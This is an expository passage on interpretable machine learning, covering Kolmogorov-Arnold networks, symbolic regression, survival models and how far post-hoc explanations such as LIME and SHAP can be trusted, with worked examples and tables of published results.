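A function f of two inputs needs ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. Only the outer functions depend on f.

Functions of one variable make a model easier to read because people can plot them, but inner functions that serve every possible f have to be very irregular. Their sums must differ for different inputs so that the outer functions can tell the inputs apart. One way to pack two numbers into one is to interleave their digits. If the first function turns 0.12 into 0.1020 and the second turns 0.34 into 0.0304, the sum is 0.1324, which contains both numbers. A function that spreads out digits like this jumps at every scale. Kolmogorov's functions are continuous, so instead of jumps they have steep rises between flatter stretches at every scale. The outer functions have to unpack the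 sums, and they can be irregular even if f is smooth.

*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced modern KANs, acknowledges that the functions in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem can be non-smooth or even fractal, which is why most researchers had considered the theorem useless for machine learning. No short formula describes such a curve, and a limited sample is not enough to determine its shape.

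### A network of smooth curves

Liu and colleagues keep the theorem's curves and sums but allow any number of layers and units. They argue that functions in science are usually smooth and built from simple steps. For example, exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) may have no smooth representation with two layers, but three layers can represent it smoothly by computing squares, then sines, then an exponential.

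A unit in a KAN only adds. Its value is

φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ),

where the x's are the outputs of the previous layer and every connection has its own φ. A KAN without hidden layers is therefore an additive model. With more layers, curves can act on sums of other curves.

Each curve has the form

φ(x) = w₁ · x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w₂ · (c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …).

The first term is a smooth function similar to ReLU that makes training easier. The B's are fixed bumps made of polynomial pieces. Each bump covers a small part of the range, so changing one coefficient c changes the curve only there. With cubic pieces on G intervals, each curve has G + 3 coefficients. If G is 10, a layer with five inputs and five outputs has 25 curves and 375 parameters, including the w's, compared with 30 parameters in an ordinary layer of the same size.

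Training adds a penalty on the average size of each curve's output, which pushes many curves towards zero, and the user then prunes those below a threshold. Finally, the user replaces each remaining curve with a formula c·f(ax + b) + d, where f comes from a hand-chosen library such as x, x², sin x and eˣ. For each f, a program tries a grid of values for a and b, finds c and d by linear regression, and measures how well the formula matches the curve. The result is a composed model that uses the same library of candidate functions at every position.

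### Working a product through the network

An additive model cannot represent xy, but a KAN can, using the same identity as two of Li's quadratic nodes:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

Suppose the network starts with five hidden units and 15 curves, and pruning leaves two units and six curves. Four of these curves are straight lines that give the first unit the value x + y and the second x − y. The other two are parabolas that turn the first unit's value z into z²/4 and the second's into −z²/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, the units have values 5 and 1, the parabolas give 6.25 and −0.25, and the sum is 6. Once the program recognises the straight lines and parabolas, algebra reduces the network's formula to xy.

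Training could just as well find xy = (x + y)²/2 − (x² + y²)/2, which also takes two hidden units and six curves. For positive inputs, exp(log x + log y) gives the same product with one hidden unit and three curves. Because these networks make identical predictions, the predictions don't determine the curves, and a parabola on one connection doesn't mean that the square of that input matters. A later version of KANs adds units that multiply, so a builder who expects products can include them directly.

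The replacement step has a similar problem. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, then z lies between −2 and 2. On that range, 50(1 − cos(0.1z)) differs from z²/4 by less than 0.004. If the learned curve is slightly off, the program may choose the cosine. The formula would work well on the original range, but at x = y = 10 it would give 71 instead of 100.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

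Liu and colleagues found that small KANs could match or beat larger ordinary networks on small scientific problems. *KAN or MLP* (2024) compared the two with equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of computation. The ordinary networks generally did better on tabular data, images, text and audio. KANs did better only at representing formulas, with lower error on seven of eight, according to *Bridging KAN and MLP* (2025). When the ordinary networks were given spline activations, they matched or beat the KANs on formulas too. The advantage therefore came mainly from the flexible curves, and less from putting one on every connection.

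The survey by Noorizadegan and colleagues is more favourable to KANs, which do better in most of the 41 comparisons it lists, although 27 report slower training per step. However, many of the comparisons come from papers that introduced a new variant of KAN, and all use ordinary networks as the baseline. Noorizadegan and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the task and on the type of curve.

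The theoretical case for KANs also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues prove that if a function has a representation with smooth enough curves, splines of degree k on G intervals can approximate it with an error of at most C/G^(k+1). With cubic splines, doubling G divides this bound by 16, however many inputs there are. They describe this as beating the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of the required model size to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But C depends on the function and its representation, so it can grow with the number of inputs, and the proof assumes that a smooth representation exists.

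Ni, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) proved in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that KANs do not escape the curse of dimensionality in general. They consider all functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to a given order are at most 1 in size. They divide the input space into N^d cells, each of which may contain a small bump or none. A network that can approximate every such function closely must be able to reproduce every pattern of bumps. For an ordinary network with W parameters, this requires W² to be at least proportional to N^d. An ordinary network can exactly copy a KAN with P spline coefficients using at most on the order of P² parameters, so P must be at least proportional to N^(d/4). With N = 3 and ignoring constants, a KAN needs at least 243 coefficients for 20 inputs, 59,049 for 40 and about 14 million for 60.

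Ordinary networks face the same kind of limit and can also have favourable rates on functions composed of simple parts. Ni and colleagues built spline networks from the known formulas of four test functions in the original KAN paper, then converted the networks exactly into ordinary ones with the activation ReLU(x)³. The converted networks had more parameters but the same error. Ordinary networks can therefore represent these compositions, and their poor results on them come from the choice of activation, the parameter budget or the training.

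Ni and colleagues then looked for the kind of function that suits KANs. Their targets add up several terms, each of which applies a function such as t² or sin t to a weighted sum of s inputs. With squares, 16 inputs and a moderate number of parameters, KANs had a clear advantage when each term used a single input (s = 1). The advantage shrank sharply when terms combined inputs, and ordinary networks usually did better with the smallest numbers of parameters, though KANs did better with the largest. A likely reason is that an ordinary network needs only one weight to include an input in a sum, whereas a KAN needs a whole curve, even if that curve is a straight line, as four of the six are in the product example.

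Handwritten digits are harder for KANs because recognising them requires combining many pixels. The table gives accuracy on test images with correct labels and on training images whose labels Ni and colleagues had replaced with random ones.

| Labels | Model | Up to 5,000 parameters | Up to 20,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Ordinary network | 87.5% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
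| Correct | KAN | 54.8% | 89.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Random | Ordinary network | 11.7% | 18.2% | 47.6% | 100.0% |
| Random | KAN | 12.3% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 19.4% |

The results on memorising random labels show how much less flexibility these KANs got from each parameter, although the task is not useful in itself. These KANs used only splines, without the extra term that makes training easier, so standard KANs may do somewhat better.

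### Repairing the replacement step

A KAN becomes a formula only if the replacement step works. *Exploring the Limitations of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Classification* (2024) found that converting the curves took a lot of manual work and still lowered accuracy. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) explain why in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. The usual program matches each curve to a formula separately, but several formulas often fit about equally well, and a small error in one layer changes the inputs to the next.

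The study's main remedy is to test each candidate function inside the network. The program replaces the most important remaining curve with each of 25 functions in turn, retrains the whole network for 100 steps each time, and keeps the function that gives the lowest overall error before moving on to the next curve. This takes up to 2,500 training steps per curve, compared with 200 for an ordinary stage of training in the study.

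Sovrano and colleagues tested this on ten physics formulas, varying the network's width, the penalty and the amount of pruning. One target was the law of friction, in which force is the product of two inputs. Although the networks had units that multiply, the median squared error was 9.49 with the usual method, compared with 0.0212 with the best in-context method. If both inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 5, the product has a variance of about 26, so the usual method left more than a third of it unexplained.

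An in-context method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, building the curves from Gaussian bumps instead of splines and replacing them one by one was enough. A variant that needs less compute, which learns a weighted mixture of all 25 functions on each connection, produced no usable model for two of the formulas at the standard settings. These scores measure prediction error, which can be low even when the formula found is not the true one.

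Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, avoid the replacement step by training with library functions from the start. Each unit begins with mixtures of functions of several weighted sums. Training gradually sharpens the mixtures until each unit has one function of one weighted sum, much like a node in Li's networks, except that the data choose the function. The method recovered x² with a relative error of 0.001%. On

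sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4cos(5x)

the error was 0.8%. Faroughi and colleagues point out that the network selected a sine, a cosine and 1/(1 + z²), all of which appear in the target. But it arranged them differently. Its output adds a cosine and a 1/(1 + z²), each applied to a combination of two sines, and the inputs of those sines combine x² with a further sine. A reader would hardly recognise the original formula in this.

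*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) lets each connection use library functions, polynomials, waves, a spline or any combination of these. Every term has a gate that training can close, and the penalty for an open gate depends on the number of parameters behind it. A spline therefore carries a large penalty and remains only where it improves the fit enough. The table compares the method with a standard KAN on four datasets. R² is the share of the variance that a model explains. The last two columns give the share of active curves that a single library function can match to within 10% of the curve's standard deviation.

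| Prediction task | R², KAN | R², gated | Parameters, KAN | Parameters, gated | Matched curves, KAN | Matched curves, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aerofoil | 0.911 | 0.912 | 450 | 104 | 14% | 33% |
| Strength of concrete | 0.915 | 0.894 | 6,720 | 76 | 26% | 82% |
| Power-plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 375 | 37 | 13% | 50% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 0.696 | 0.682 | 450 | 61 | 3% | 25% |

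The gated networks are much smaller and about as accurate. Bagrow and Bongard warn that matching each curve to a function doesn't make the whole formula readable, and the concrete model still has 61 active curves. Their only comparisons are with other KANs. On the aerofoil data, both networks have a typical error of about 2.0 decibels. This is close to the error of an additive model with pairs in the CALM benchmark and worse than XGBoost's, although the two studies divided the data differently.

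A strong penalty can also remove essential behavior from a model. In a simulated ecosystem of three species, the true populations are chaotic, meaning small differences grow over time. At the default penalty, the median gated network still predicted the next step closely, but small differences no longer grew in its predictions.

### Survival with CoxKAN

Doctors often use the Cox model to estimate how long patients will survive. It writes the risk of death at time t as

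h(t, x) = h₀(t) · exp(θ(x)),

where h₀ is a baseline shared by all patients and θ is a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics. Knottenbelt, McGough and colleagues (2025), in *CoxKAN*, replace the weighted sum with a KAN. After pruning, their program turns a curve into a straight line if the line explains more than 99% of its variation. Otherwise it tries a library of 22 functions, and if none is suitable it searches for a longer formula.

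On four simulated datasets, the pruned networks dropped all the irrelevant inputs, and the method recovered three of the four true formulas. For the fourth, it found a wrong formula that predicted just as well as the true one. The next table shows the C-index on real patients, which is roughly the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies or relapses first.

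| Patients | Cox model | Deep network (DeepSurv) | CoxKAN formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness in hospital (SUPPORT) | 0.583 | 0.618 | 0.623 |
| Breast cancer (GBSG) | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.683 |
| Breast cancer (METABRIC) | 0.632 | 0.643 | 0.650 |
| Adults with blood protein tests (FLCHAIN) | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| Children with kidney tumours (NWTCO) | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.722 |

The formulas were about as accurate as the trained networks they came from, with scores that differed by at most 0.005. The replacement step may have lost so little accuracy here because the networks were small and most of their curves were simple.

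In the network fitted to the SUPPORT data, the effect of age depends on whether a patient has cancer. Knottenbelt and colleagues report that in patients whose cancer has not spread, risk falls until age 60 and then rises, but in their discussion they attribute this pattern to patients whose cancer has spread. A formula therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will interpret a model correctly, since even the people who built this one mixed up its most prominent result. They also consider such an interaction extremely hard to find with existing survival models. But the additive model for pneumonia showed an interaction between age and cancer in a single heatmap, and Knottenbelt and colleagues' comparison includes no additive model with both single-variable curves and pairwise terms.

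CoxKAN's advantage disappeared on genetic data, which had 148 to 429 inputs and only 284 to 811 patients for training. Its average C-index was 0.668, the same as that of a Cox model with a penalty that removes inputs. Genes do interact, but there was not enough data to learn how, and the procedure for choosing the settings usually selected networks without hidden layers, which cannot represent interactions. Knottenbelt and colleagues add that CoxKAN's performance varied with the starting values and settings.

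### Searching over whole formulas

Symbolic regression treats the formula itself as the unknown. A computer can store a formula as a tree, with inputs and constants at the leaves and operations such as + or sin at the other nodes. The tree for xy has a single multiplication, which is far simpler than the KAN's six curves.

Many programs search for formulas by imitating evolution. They start with random formulas represented as trees, fit the constants, and discard the formulas that do worst. They then change the rest by replacing one operation with another or exchanging branches between two trees, and repeat the process many times. A penalty on length keeps the formulas short. Faroughi and colleagues note that the search can take a lot of computation and that formulas tend to grow longer without becoming much better.

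The difficulty is the number of possibilities. Xu, Honorio and Wang (2017), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Compositional Nonparametric Prediction*, study trees with k additions or multiplications and k + 1 ends. Each end applies one of q basis functions to one of p inputs. There are at most

4k · k! · (pq)^(k+1)

such trees. With ten inputs, 20 functions and three operations, this is about 115 billion, whereas Zhan and Kang recommend starting with at most 27 forms.

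Choosing from so many formulas increases the estimation error, but less than these numbers suggest. Xu and colleagues measure error on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the basis functions lie between −1 and 1 and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases then exceeds the error on n examples by at most

2√((k + 1)/n) + √(((k + 1) log(pq) + log(8k · k!) + log(1/δ))/(2n))

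for every tree at once. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the trees above have a bound of 0.078. If there are 1,000 inputs instead of ten, it rises only to 0.089, because the number of candidates enters through its logarithm. Xu and colleagues also prove that the required number of examples must grow at least like k log(pq) − log(k!), so for small trees no method can do much better.

The bound holds for whichever tree the search returns, but it doesn't help the search find a good one. Xu and colleagues use a greedy procedure that may miss the best tree. Their trees apply basis functions only to the original inputs, so the library must already contain a formula such as exp(sin x).

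### GoodRegressor and the depth of a hierarchy

*GoodRegressor* (Jang, 2025) directly controls the depth of its search for a weighted sum of terms that predicts a property of a material. For one dataset, it chooses 20 quantities from 358, such as atomic masses and radii. There are about 3 × 10³² possible combinations, so more than 2,000 processors each test a regularly spaced sample of them. The program then improves the best combinations by exchanging quantities and trying 109 transformations of each quantity, including logarithms, sines and square roots.

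It then adds products and quotients of the transformed quantities to the list of candidates and searches again for a sum with one fewer term. Each round can multiply or divide terms from the previous one, so the number of quantities in a term can double. After three rounds, a term may combine eight quantities. Jang repeats the procedure on ten random divisions of the data and combines the ten formulas.

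The table shows the results on held-out materials. The best depth is the number of rounds after which the cross-validated R² was highest.

| Property | Data points | GoodRegressor (R²) | Best other method (R²) | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy barrier for moving oxygen ions | 483 | 0.726 | 0.667 | 2 to 7 rounds |
| Scale factor for their conductivity | 483 | 0.654 | 0.574 | 0 to 10 rounds |
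| Conductivity of sodium-ion materials | 180 | 0.862 | 0.828 | About 0 rounds |
| Critical temperature of superconducting oxides | 1,358 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 3 to 7 rounds |

GoodRegressor had the highest R² on three of the four properties, but its advantage partly depends on the measure. For the energy barrier, its average absolute error was 148 units, compared with 133 for the best competitor. Jang calls its result for superconductors comparable to those of the best black-box models, but LightGBM explained 12 percentage points more of the variance.

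For the energy barrier and the critical temperature, accuracy first rose with depth and then fell. For the sodium-ion materials, extra depth did little to improve accuracy. Jang interprets the best depth as reflecting how entangled the physical quantities are, strongly in superconductors and weakly in sodium-ion materials. But each round also removes a term, so accuracy may fall because the formula has too few terms rather than because the terms are too complex. The sodium-ion dataset is also the smallest, so it may contain too little data to learn deeper interactions. Running the search at different depths with a fixed number of terms and equal sample sizes would help separate these effects.

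The results support choosing the depth with held-out data instead of making the hierarchy as deep as possible. This agrees with Zhan and Kang's advice to start with two layers.

Depth also makes the search much larger. Jang estimates that there are about 10⁴⁵⁷ possible models for the energy barrier. In a bound like that of Xu and colleagues, choosing among M forms with n data points adds about √(log M/(2n)). With 483 data points, this is 0.06 for 27 forms and 1.04 for 10⁴⁵⁷, which is too high to be informative. The evidence for GoodRegressor's accuracy therefore comes entirely from the held-out materials. The program also requires every term to have a p-value below 0.05, but after such a long search these p-values no longer have their usual meaning. The final model is also hard to read because it combines ten formulas that may each have more than a dozen terms.

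### What the expert still chooses

None of these methods works without human choices, but they leave different things to the data.

| Method | People choose | Data determine |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and Kang's composed models | Inputs, layers, a candidate set for each place | The function at each place, parameters |
| KAN | Inputs, layers and units, type of curve | Every curve |
| KAN with formulas | The same, and one library for all places | The function on each connection, parameters |
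| CoxKAN | Clinical inputs, the form of the Cox model, a library | The formula for a patient's relative risk |
| GoodRegressor | Measured quantities, transformations, starting number of terms | Terms, depth, coefficients |
| Trees of Xu and colleagues | Inputs, basis functions, maximum size | The tree and its weights |

When the functions are learned, the expert loses control over the model's intermediate variables. Zhan and Kang's users can decide that an intermediate variable should be a standardised outcome, whereas a hidden unit in a KAN is whatever sum turned out to be useful. Its curve may have a simple formula even if its input has no name.

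Researchers can still use expert knowledge to choose the inputs and the library of functions. For the concrete data, Bagrow and Bongard supplied the ratio of water to cement and the logarithm of the concrete's age, because engineers know that strength grows roughly with the logarithm of time. In a model they examined closely, the four most important hidden units used the logarithm of age but not the age itself. The largest of these units combined a straight line with two waves, although nothing about hardening concrete is periodic. For the ecosystem data, the library included fractions like those in the equations that generated the data.

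Experts can also check a model after training, even if they did not choose its functions. For example, concrete should not weaken as it cures. When Bagrow and Bongard varied the age in 181 recipes, the predicted strength fell by more than one megapascal in 64% of recipes with the standard KAN and in 9% with the gated network, although the standard KAN had the smaller test error. This check needs only the model's predictions, so it works equally well for a deep network that nobody can interpret.

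## Explaining a trained network afterwards

Most post-hoc explanation methods change a network's inputs and summarise how the output responds. They work this way because, as Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, the inputs and outputs are usually the only parts of a network that mean anything to people. LIME and SHAP, the best-known examples, both give one number per input for a single prediction.

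### Two explanations of one price

Suppose a network predicts what a plumber will charge and has learned exactly that price = hours × hourly rate. For a 5-hour job at £40 per hour, it predicts £200.

LIME creates many inputs close to this one, runs the network on them and fits a linear regression to the results. If the new inputs are spread evenly around the job, the regression gives

200 + 40 × (hours − 5) + 5 × (rate − 40).

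For a 5-hour job at £40 an hour, another hour adds £40 to the price, and another pound on the hourly rate adds £5. Estimates based on these two figures are accurate for similar jobs but get worse as the jobs differ more. For 8 hours at £60 an hour, the estimate is £420, but the actual price is £480.

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. To calculate each input's share, known in game theory as its Shapley value, SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Suppose that jobs take 2 hours on average, that the average rate is £30 per hour, and that hours and rates are independent.

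| Known inputs | Expected price |
|---|---|
| Neither | £60 |
| Hours only | £150 |
| Rate only | £80 |
| Both | £200 |

If the hours come first, they add £90 and the rate then adds £50. If the rate comes first, it adds £20 and the hours then add £120. The averages are £105 for the hours and £35 for the rate, which add up to the £140 difference between this job and an average one.

The order matters because the inputs interact. The extra hours alone add £90, the higher rate alone adds £20, and the remaining £30 arises only because both are above average. SHAP splits that £30 equally between the two inputs, although nothing about the job makes an equal split more correct than any other.

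SHAP also needs predictions for jobs that may never occur. The usual version estimates the expected price when only the hours are known by combining 5 hours with every rate in the data. If long jobs always had low rates, many of these combinations would be unrealistic, but the network's predictions for them would still affect the explanation of a realistic job.

### In what sense SHAP is a composed model

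The SHAP explanation of the plumber's price is itself a short formula:

60 + 105z₁ + 35z₂,

where z₁ is 1 if the hours are known and 0 if not, and z₂ does the same for the rate. Zhan and Kang count some additive methods of this kind as special cases of their framework. They don't work out the connection, but the formula has the right shape, with a sum at the top and one base function θz for each input below it. It is exact when both inputs are known or neither is. With only the hours known it gives £165 instead of £150.

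This small composed model describes one job, not the network. Its inputs record which facts are known, so it cannot price another job, and every new job needs new coefficients. A very different pricing rule,

35 × hours + 3.5 × rate − 115,

has the same average, gives the same price for this job and has the same SHAP values. For 8 hours at £60 it gives £375, more than £100 below the network's price. The composed model θ × hours × rate covers every job with a single parameter.

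### When an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) examine the extent of this ambiguity. They published the first version in August 2025 and replaced its central definition in the November 2026 revision.

The definition starts with all the functions that the recipient of an explanation considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one case rules out the functions that predict something else for that case, and learning the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, for other cases drawn at random, there is some chance that it rules out a combination of predictions that was possible before it. If every combination remains possible, the recipient has learned nothing certain about how the model treats other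 cases.

The table lists the main theorems. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £30,000 and age over 40", together with its precision, which is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same label. A counterfactual is a similar case with a different label.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope for each input) | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope, or any polynomial | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes, or a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients |
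| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or an additive model built from such trees | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with less than perfect precision | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function with a known limit on its slope if the counterfactual's score is also given |

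Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative for trees of any depth, because each guarantees the same label throughout a region. But practical programs search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. All the theorems assume tabular data with a positive probability density and explanations calculated without error.

The proofs change a function only away from the sampled cases. Adding 0.001 × sin(5000x) to the function x changes each prediction by at most 0.001 but raises the slope at zero from 1 to 6. A recipient who can't rule out such ripples learns nothing from the slope. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as a variant of the gradient, although LIME averages over a neighbourhood and the theorem concerns the slope at a single point.

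The SHAP values for the plumber's job depend only on the overall average price and on jobs with exactly 5 hours or exactly £40 per hour. Randomly drawn jobs almost never match either number, and a deep enough tree can give each drawn job its own leaf. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it can do this for at most 2^K jobs.

The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP describes them well. An input's SHAP value is the height of its curve at the input's value, minus the curve's average height. But if the curve can have any number of steps, its height at 5 hours implies nothing about its height at 5.1 hours. Someone who has the model itself can read both heights from the plot.

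Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem. This is partly because their definition requires certainty, and they leave probabilistic arguments to future work. A thousand SHAP values along a smooth curve would make a smooth curve likely but not certain.

The positive results are also limited. The proof excludes nothing unless there are more cases than leaves, and a tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. A recipient who knows that the plumber's price has the form θ × hours × rate needs no explanation, because they can work out from a price of £200 for 5 hours at £40 that θ is 1.

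### One library, fitted to a network and to the data

Knowing the whole formula is clearly better than having a few numbers about one case, but a formula can come from a network as well as from data. *Interpreting and generalizing deep learning in physics-based problems with functional linear models* (Arzani, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) fitted the same candidate functions to the outputs of trained networks and, separately, to the data the networks had learned from.

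The inputs are maps of 28 by 28 points, such as the stiffness of a material at each point. A typical base function adds up the whole map f with weights that fall with distance:

∬ exp(−((x − ζ)² + (y − η)²)/β) f(ζ, η) dζ dη.

The function measures how the input around the point (x, y) affects the output there, and β sets how far that influence extends. Each library contains 58 to 2,162 such functions, including squares and other transformations, with many values of β. A penalized linear regression then selects among them.

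The networks predicted the energy stored in a stretched material, the highest speed of a fluid in a porous medium, a map of the fluid's speed, a detailed map of blood flow in a narrowed artery based on a coarse map, and the stress on the artery's wall. Arzani and colleagues tested the models on held-out cases from the training range and on cases outside it, with softer materials, porous regions in new positions, finer patterns or faster blood flow. The table gives the mean absolute error.

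| Prediction | Inside: network | Inside: fitted to network | Inside: fitted to data | Outside: network | Outside: fitted to network | Outside: fitted to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, digit-shaped patterns | 9.49 | 7.63 | 7.31 | 23.98 | 12.53 | 8.93 |
| Energy, patterns with letters | 12.23 | 13.33 | 13.64 | 141.69 | 116.88 | 90.57 |
| Highest fluid speed | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.17 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
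| Map of fluid speed | 0.0087 | 0.0062 | 0.0061 | 0.014 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |
| Detailed map of blood flow | 0.0006 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Stress on the artery wall | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 0.0013 | 0.18 | 0.046 | 0.042 |

Outside the training range, both readable models beat the network on every task except the detailed map of blood flow. On that task, the network's error was about half as large outside the range and seven times smaller inside it. The library for this task had only 128 functions, compared with 2,162 for the stress in the same artery. Arzani and colleagues report that other ranges of β did no better on the training data.

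Outside the range, fitting the functions directly to the data was always at least as accurate as fitting them to the network. If the aim is a formula for the physical system, the network is therefore an unnecessary step.

The copy models the material more accurately than the network does, so it misrepresents the network it is meant to explain. For digit-shaped patterns outside the range, the network's mean error was 23.98 and the copy's was 12.53, so their predictions must differ by at least 11.45 on average.

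A readable copy of a network can be about as accurate as the network over a narrow range. In a sixth problem, Arzani and colleagues kept the porous region in one place and used a network to predict the flow at 100 levels of permeability. The copy had an error of 0.0016, compared with 0.0018 for the network. A readable model fitted to the true flow over the same range had an error of 0.00017, but they call this comparison unfair because the network had learned a much wider range.

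Several details of the comparison favour the readable models. The network for the fluid map trained on only 180 simulations, and the networks for the material had no regularisation to limit overfitting. For the highest fluid speed, the usual penalty gave poor results on the cases outside the range, so Arzani and colleagues switched to another. Those cases were therefore no longer an independent test. The new penalty also keeps most of the library's 128 functions, which makes the formula harder to read. Arzani and colleagues leave the physical interpretation of all the formulas to future work.

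Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, attempt part of that interpretation. They remove the functions that transform a whole integral, so the prediction becomes a plain sum. Because an integral over a map equals the sum of the integrals over its four quarters, they can calculate exactly how much each quarter contributes. Subtracting the quarter's average contribution then gives its SHAP value in this model, without the need to invent inputs.

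They applied this to simulated blood flow in a brain aneurysm, where the model predicts stress on the vessel wall from the speed of the blood in a nearby plane. The contribution of the lower-right quarter correlated strongly with the predicted maximum stress (0.84) and almost not at all with the predicted average stress. Blood speed changes steeply in this quarter, and such changes are physically linked to stress on the wall.

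As a check, Alishiri and Arzani trained a separate network to predict a map of the stress. They applied SHAP to it, and also measured how much the error rose when they blanked out each quarter in turn. Both methods ranked the lower-right quarter first, as the readable model did, but ranked last the quarter that the readable model ranked second. The comparison uses different models and different measures of importance, so both the agreement and the disagreement are weak evidence about which explanation is right. Even the top-ranked quarter's contribution had an average correlation of only 0.31 with the predicted map.

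The exact division came with much larger errors. On the stress map, the readable model's mean error was 0.0733, compared with 0.0087 for a Fourier neural operator, a deep network designed for such maps. In predicting the drag on a rapidly pitching wing, the errors were 0.0712 and 0.0005, respectively. The test cases were moments from the same simulations as the training data, so the network's advantage may not hold for a new patient or wing.

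### Rudin's case for replacing the network

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, courts, banks and hospitals should use models that people can read instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. Tull and colleagues, who share this view, summarise the argument. An explanation that matched the network completely would be equal to it, so nobody would need the network. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that is right in 90% of cases misleads people in the other 10%.

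Rudin adds that knowing which inputs mattered is not enough to know how the network used them. A map of the important pixels in a photograph can look the same for the label "husky" as for the label "flute".

The argument also depends on readable models being as accurate as black boxes, which Rudin holds they often are. This is plausible for tables of clinical data, where additive models predicted deaths from pneumonia slightly better than random forests did. But for the aneurysm, the readable model's error on the stress map was eight times the network's.

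An explanation can be simpler than the network without being wrong. SHAP's £105 and £35 correctly answer a narrow question, and a true statement that an input has no effect can be much shorter than the model it describes. The theorems of Günther and colleagues support the weaker conclusion that a correct answer about one case may imply nothing about any other, which still matters to someone who has been refused a loan.

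Günther and colleagues still consider post-hoc explanations helpful for exploring data or finding errors in code, where a false lead does little harm. For riskier uses, they suggest also giving recipients information such as a limit on how quickly the model's predictions can change. Someone would then have to establish that limit for the network in question.

Readable models also take a lot of effort to build. Tull and colleagues accept that a good one may need experts, causal analysis and separate work for each application. They think high-stakes decisions justify this effort more often than people assume.

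Neither a readable model nor an explanation of a trained network shows whether changing an input would change the outcome in the world. In an example that Tull and colleagues adapt, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a salary £5,000 higher and two pets would have led to approval. This may describe the bank's model accurately, but getting pets does not make anyone more likely to repay. If the model were readable, the bank's staff could notice the term for pets and remove it, much as doctors removed the protective effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. If they left it in, its coefficient would mislead the applicant as much as the bank's explanation does.

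### Explanations that use a model's parts

Tull and colleagues draw models as diagrams, with boxes for functions and wires for the quantities that pass between them. They use category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, to separate the wiring from what each box computes. They call a model compositionally interpretable if every wire and box has a meaning for people.

A composed model meets this condition if its intermediate variables have names in the field, but an ordinary network does not, even with a careful diagram. The definition sets no limit on size, so a list of ten thousand clear rules qualifies even though nobody could understand it all at once.

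The simplest explanation uses missing connections. If no path leads from an input to a quantity, changing the input cannot affect that quantity. Tull and colleagues describe a language model with a separate wire for each person in a text. In "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire", no path leads from Claire to Bob, so information about Claire cannot affect the model's output about Bob. A fully connected network usually lacks this guarantee because every input has a path to every output.

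In a second technique, diagram surgery, a user replaces a box or fixes the value on a wire. In the same text, the user can replace "hired" with "fired" and see whether the model still classifies Bob as employed. Surgery can also show how an input affects the output. Suppose a new value of one input changes both an intermediate variable and the output. If holding that variable at its new value always produces the new output, whatever the other variables are, the input changed the output through that variable. People can perform the same operation on a deep network, but the result explains little if the unit they change has no meaning.

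Rewriting a model's diagram resembles algebra, because each step replaces one part with an equal part. Suppose a text states that Bob is in the kitchen, Claire is in the garden and Alice follows Bob, and the model has to say where Alice is. Suppose two equations hold for the model's parts: following someone puts a person in the same place, and asking where someone is returns that place. Applying these equations step by step proves that the answer is "the kitchen". The proof covers every text of this form, including those nobody has tested.

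The equations used for rewriting have to be true of the model. Builders can design them in, encourage them during training or look for them after training. Even if people found that an ordinary network treats employed homeowners as reliable and gives loans to reliable applicants, they could not conclude that it gives loans to employed homeowners, because it may process the complete application differently. For rule lists, rewriting only means following the rules that apply. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that rewriting works for richer models trained on real tasks.

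### Rearranging a trained network

These techniques would be more widely useful if people could find meaningful parts in existing networks, but Tull and colleagues doubt that they can. Training rewards a network for correct outputs, not for using human concepts, and some training methods tend to spread information over many units.

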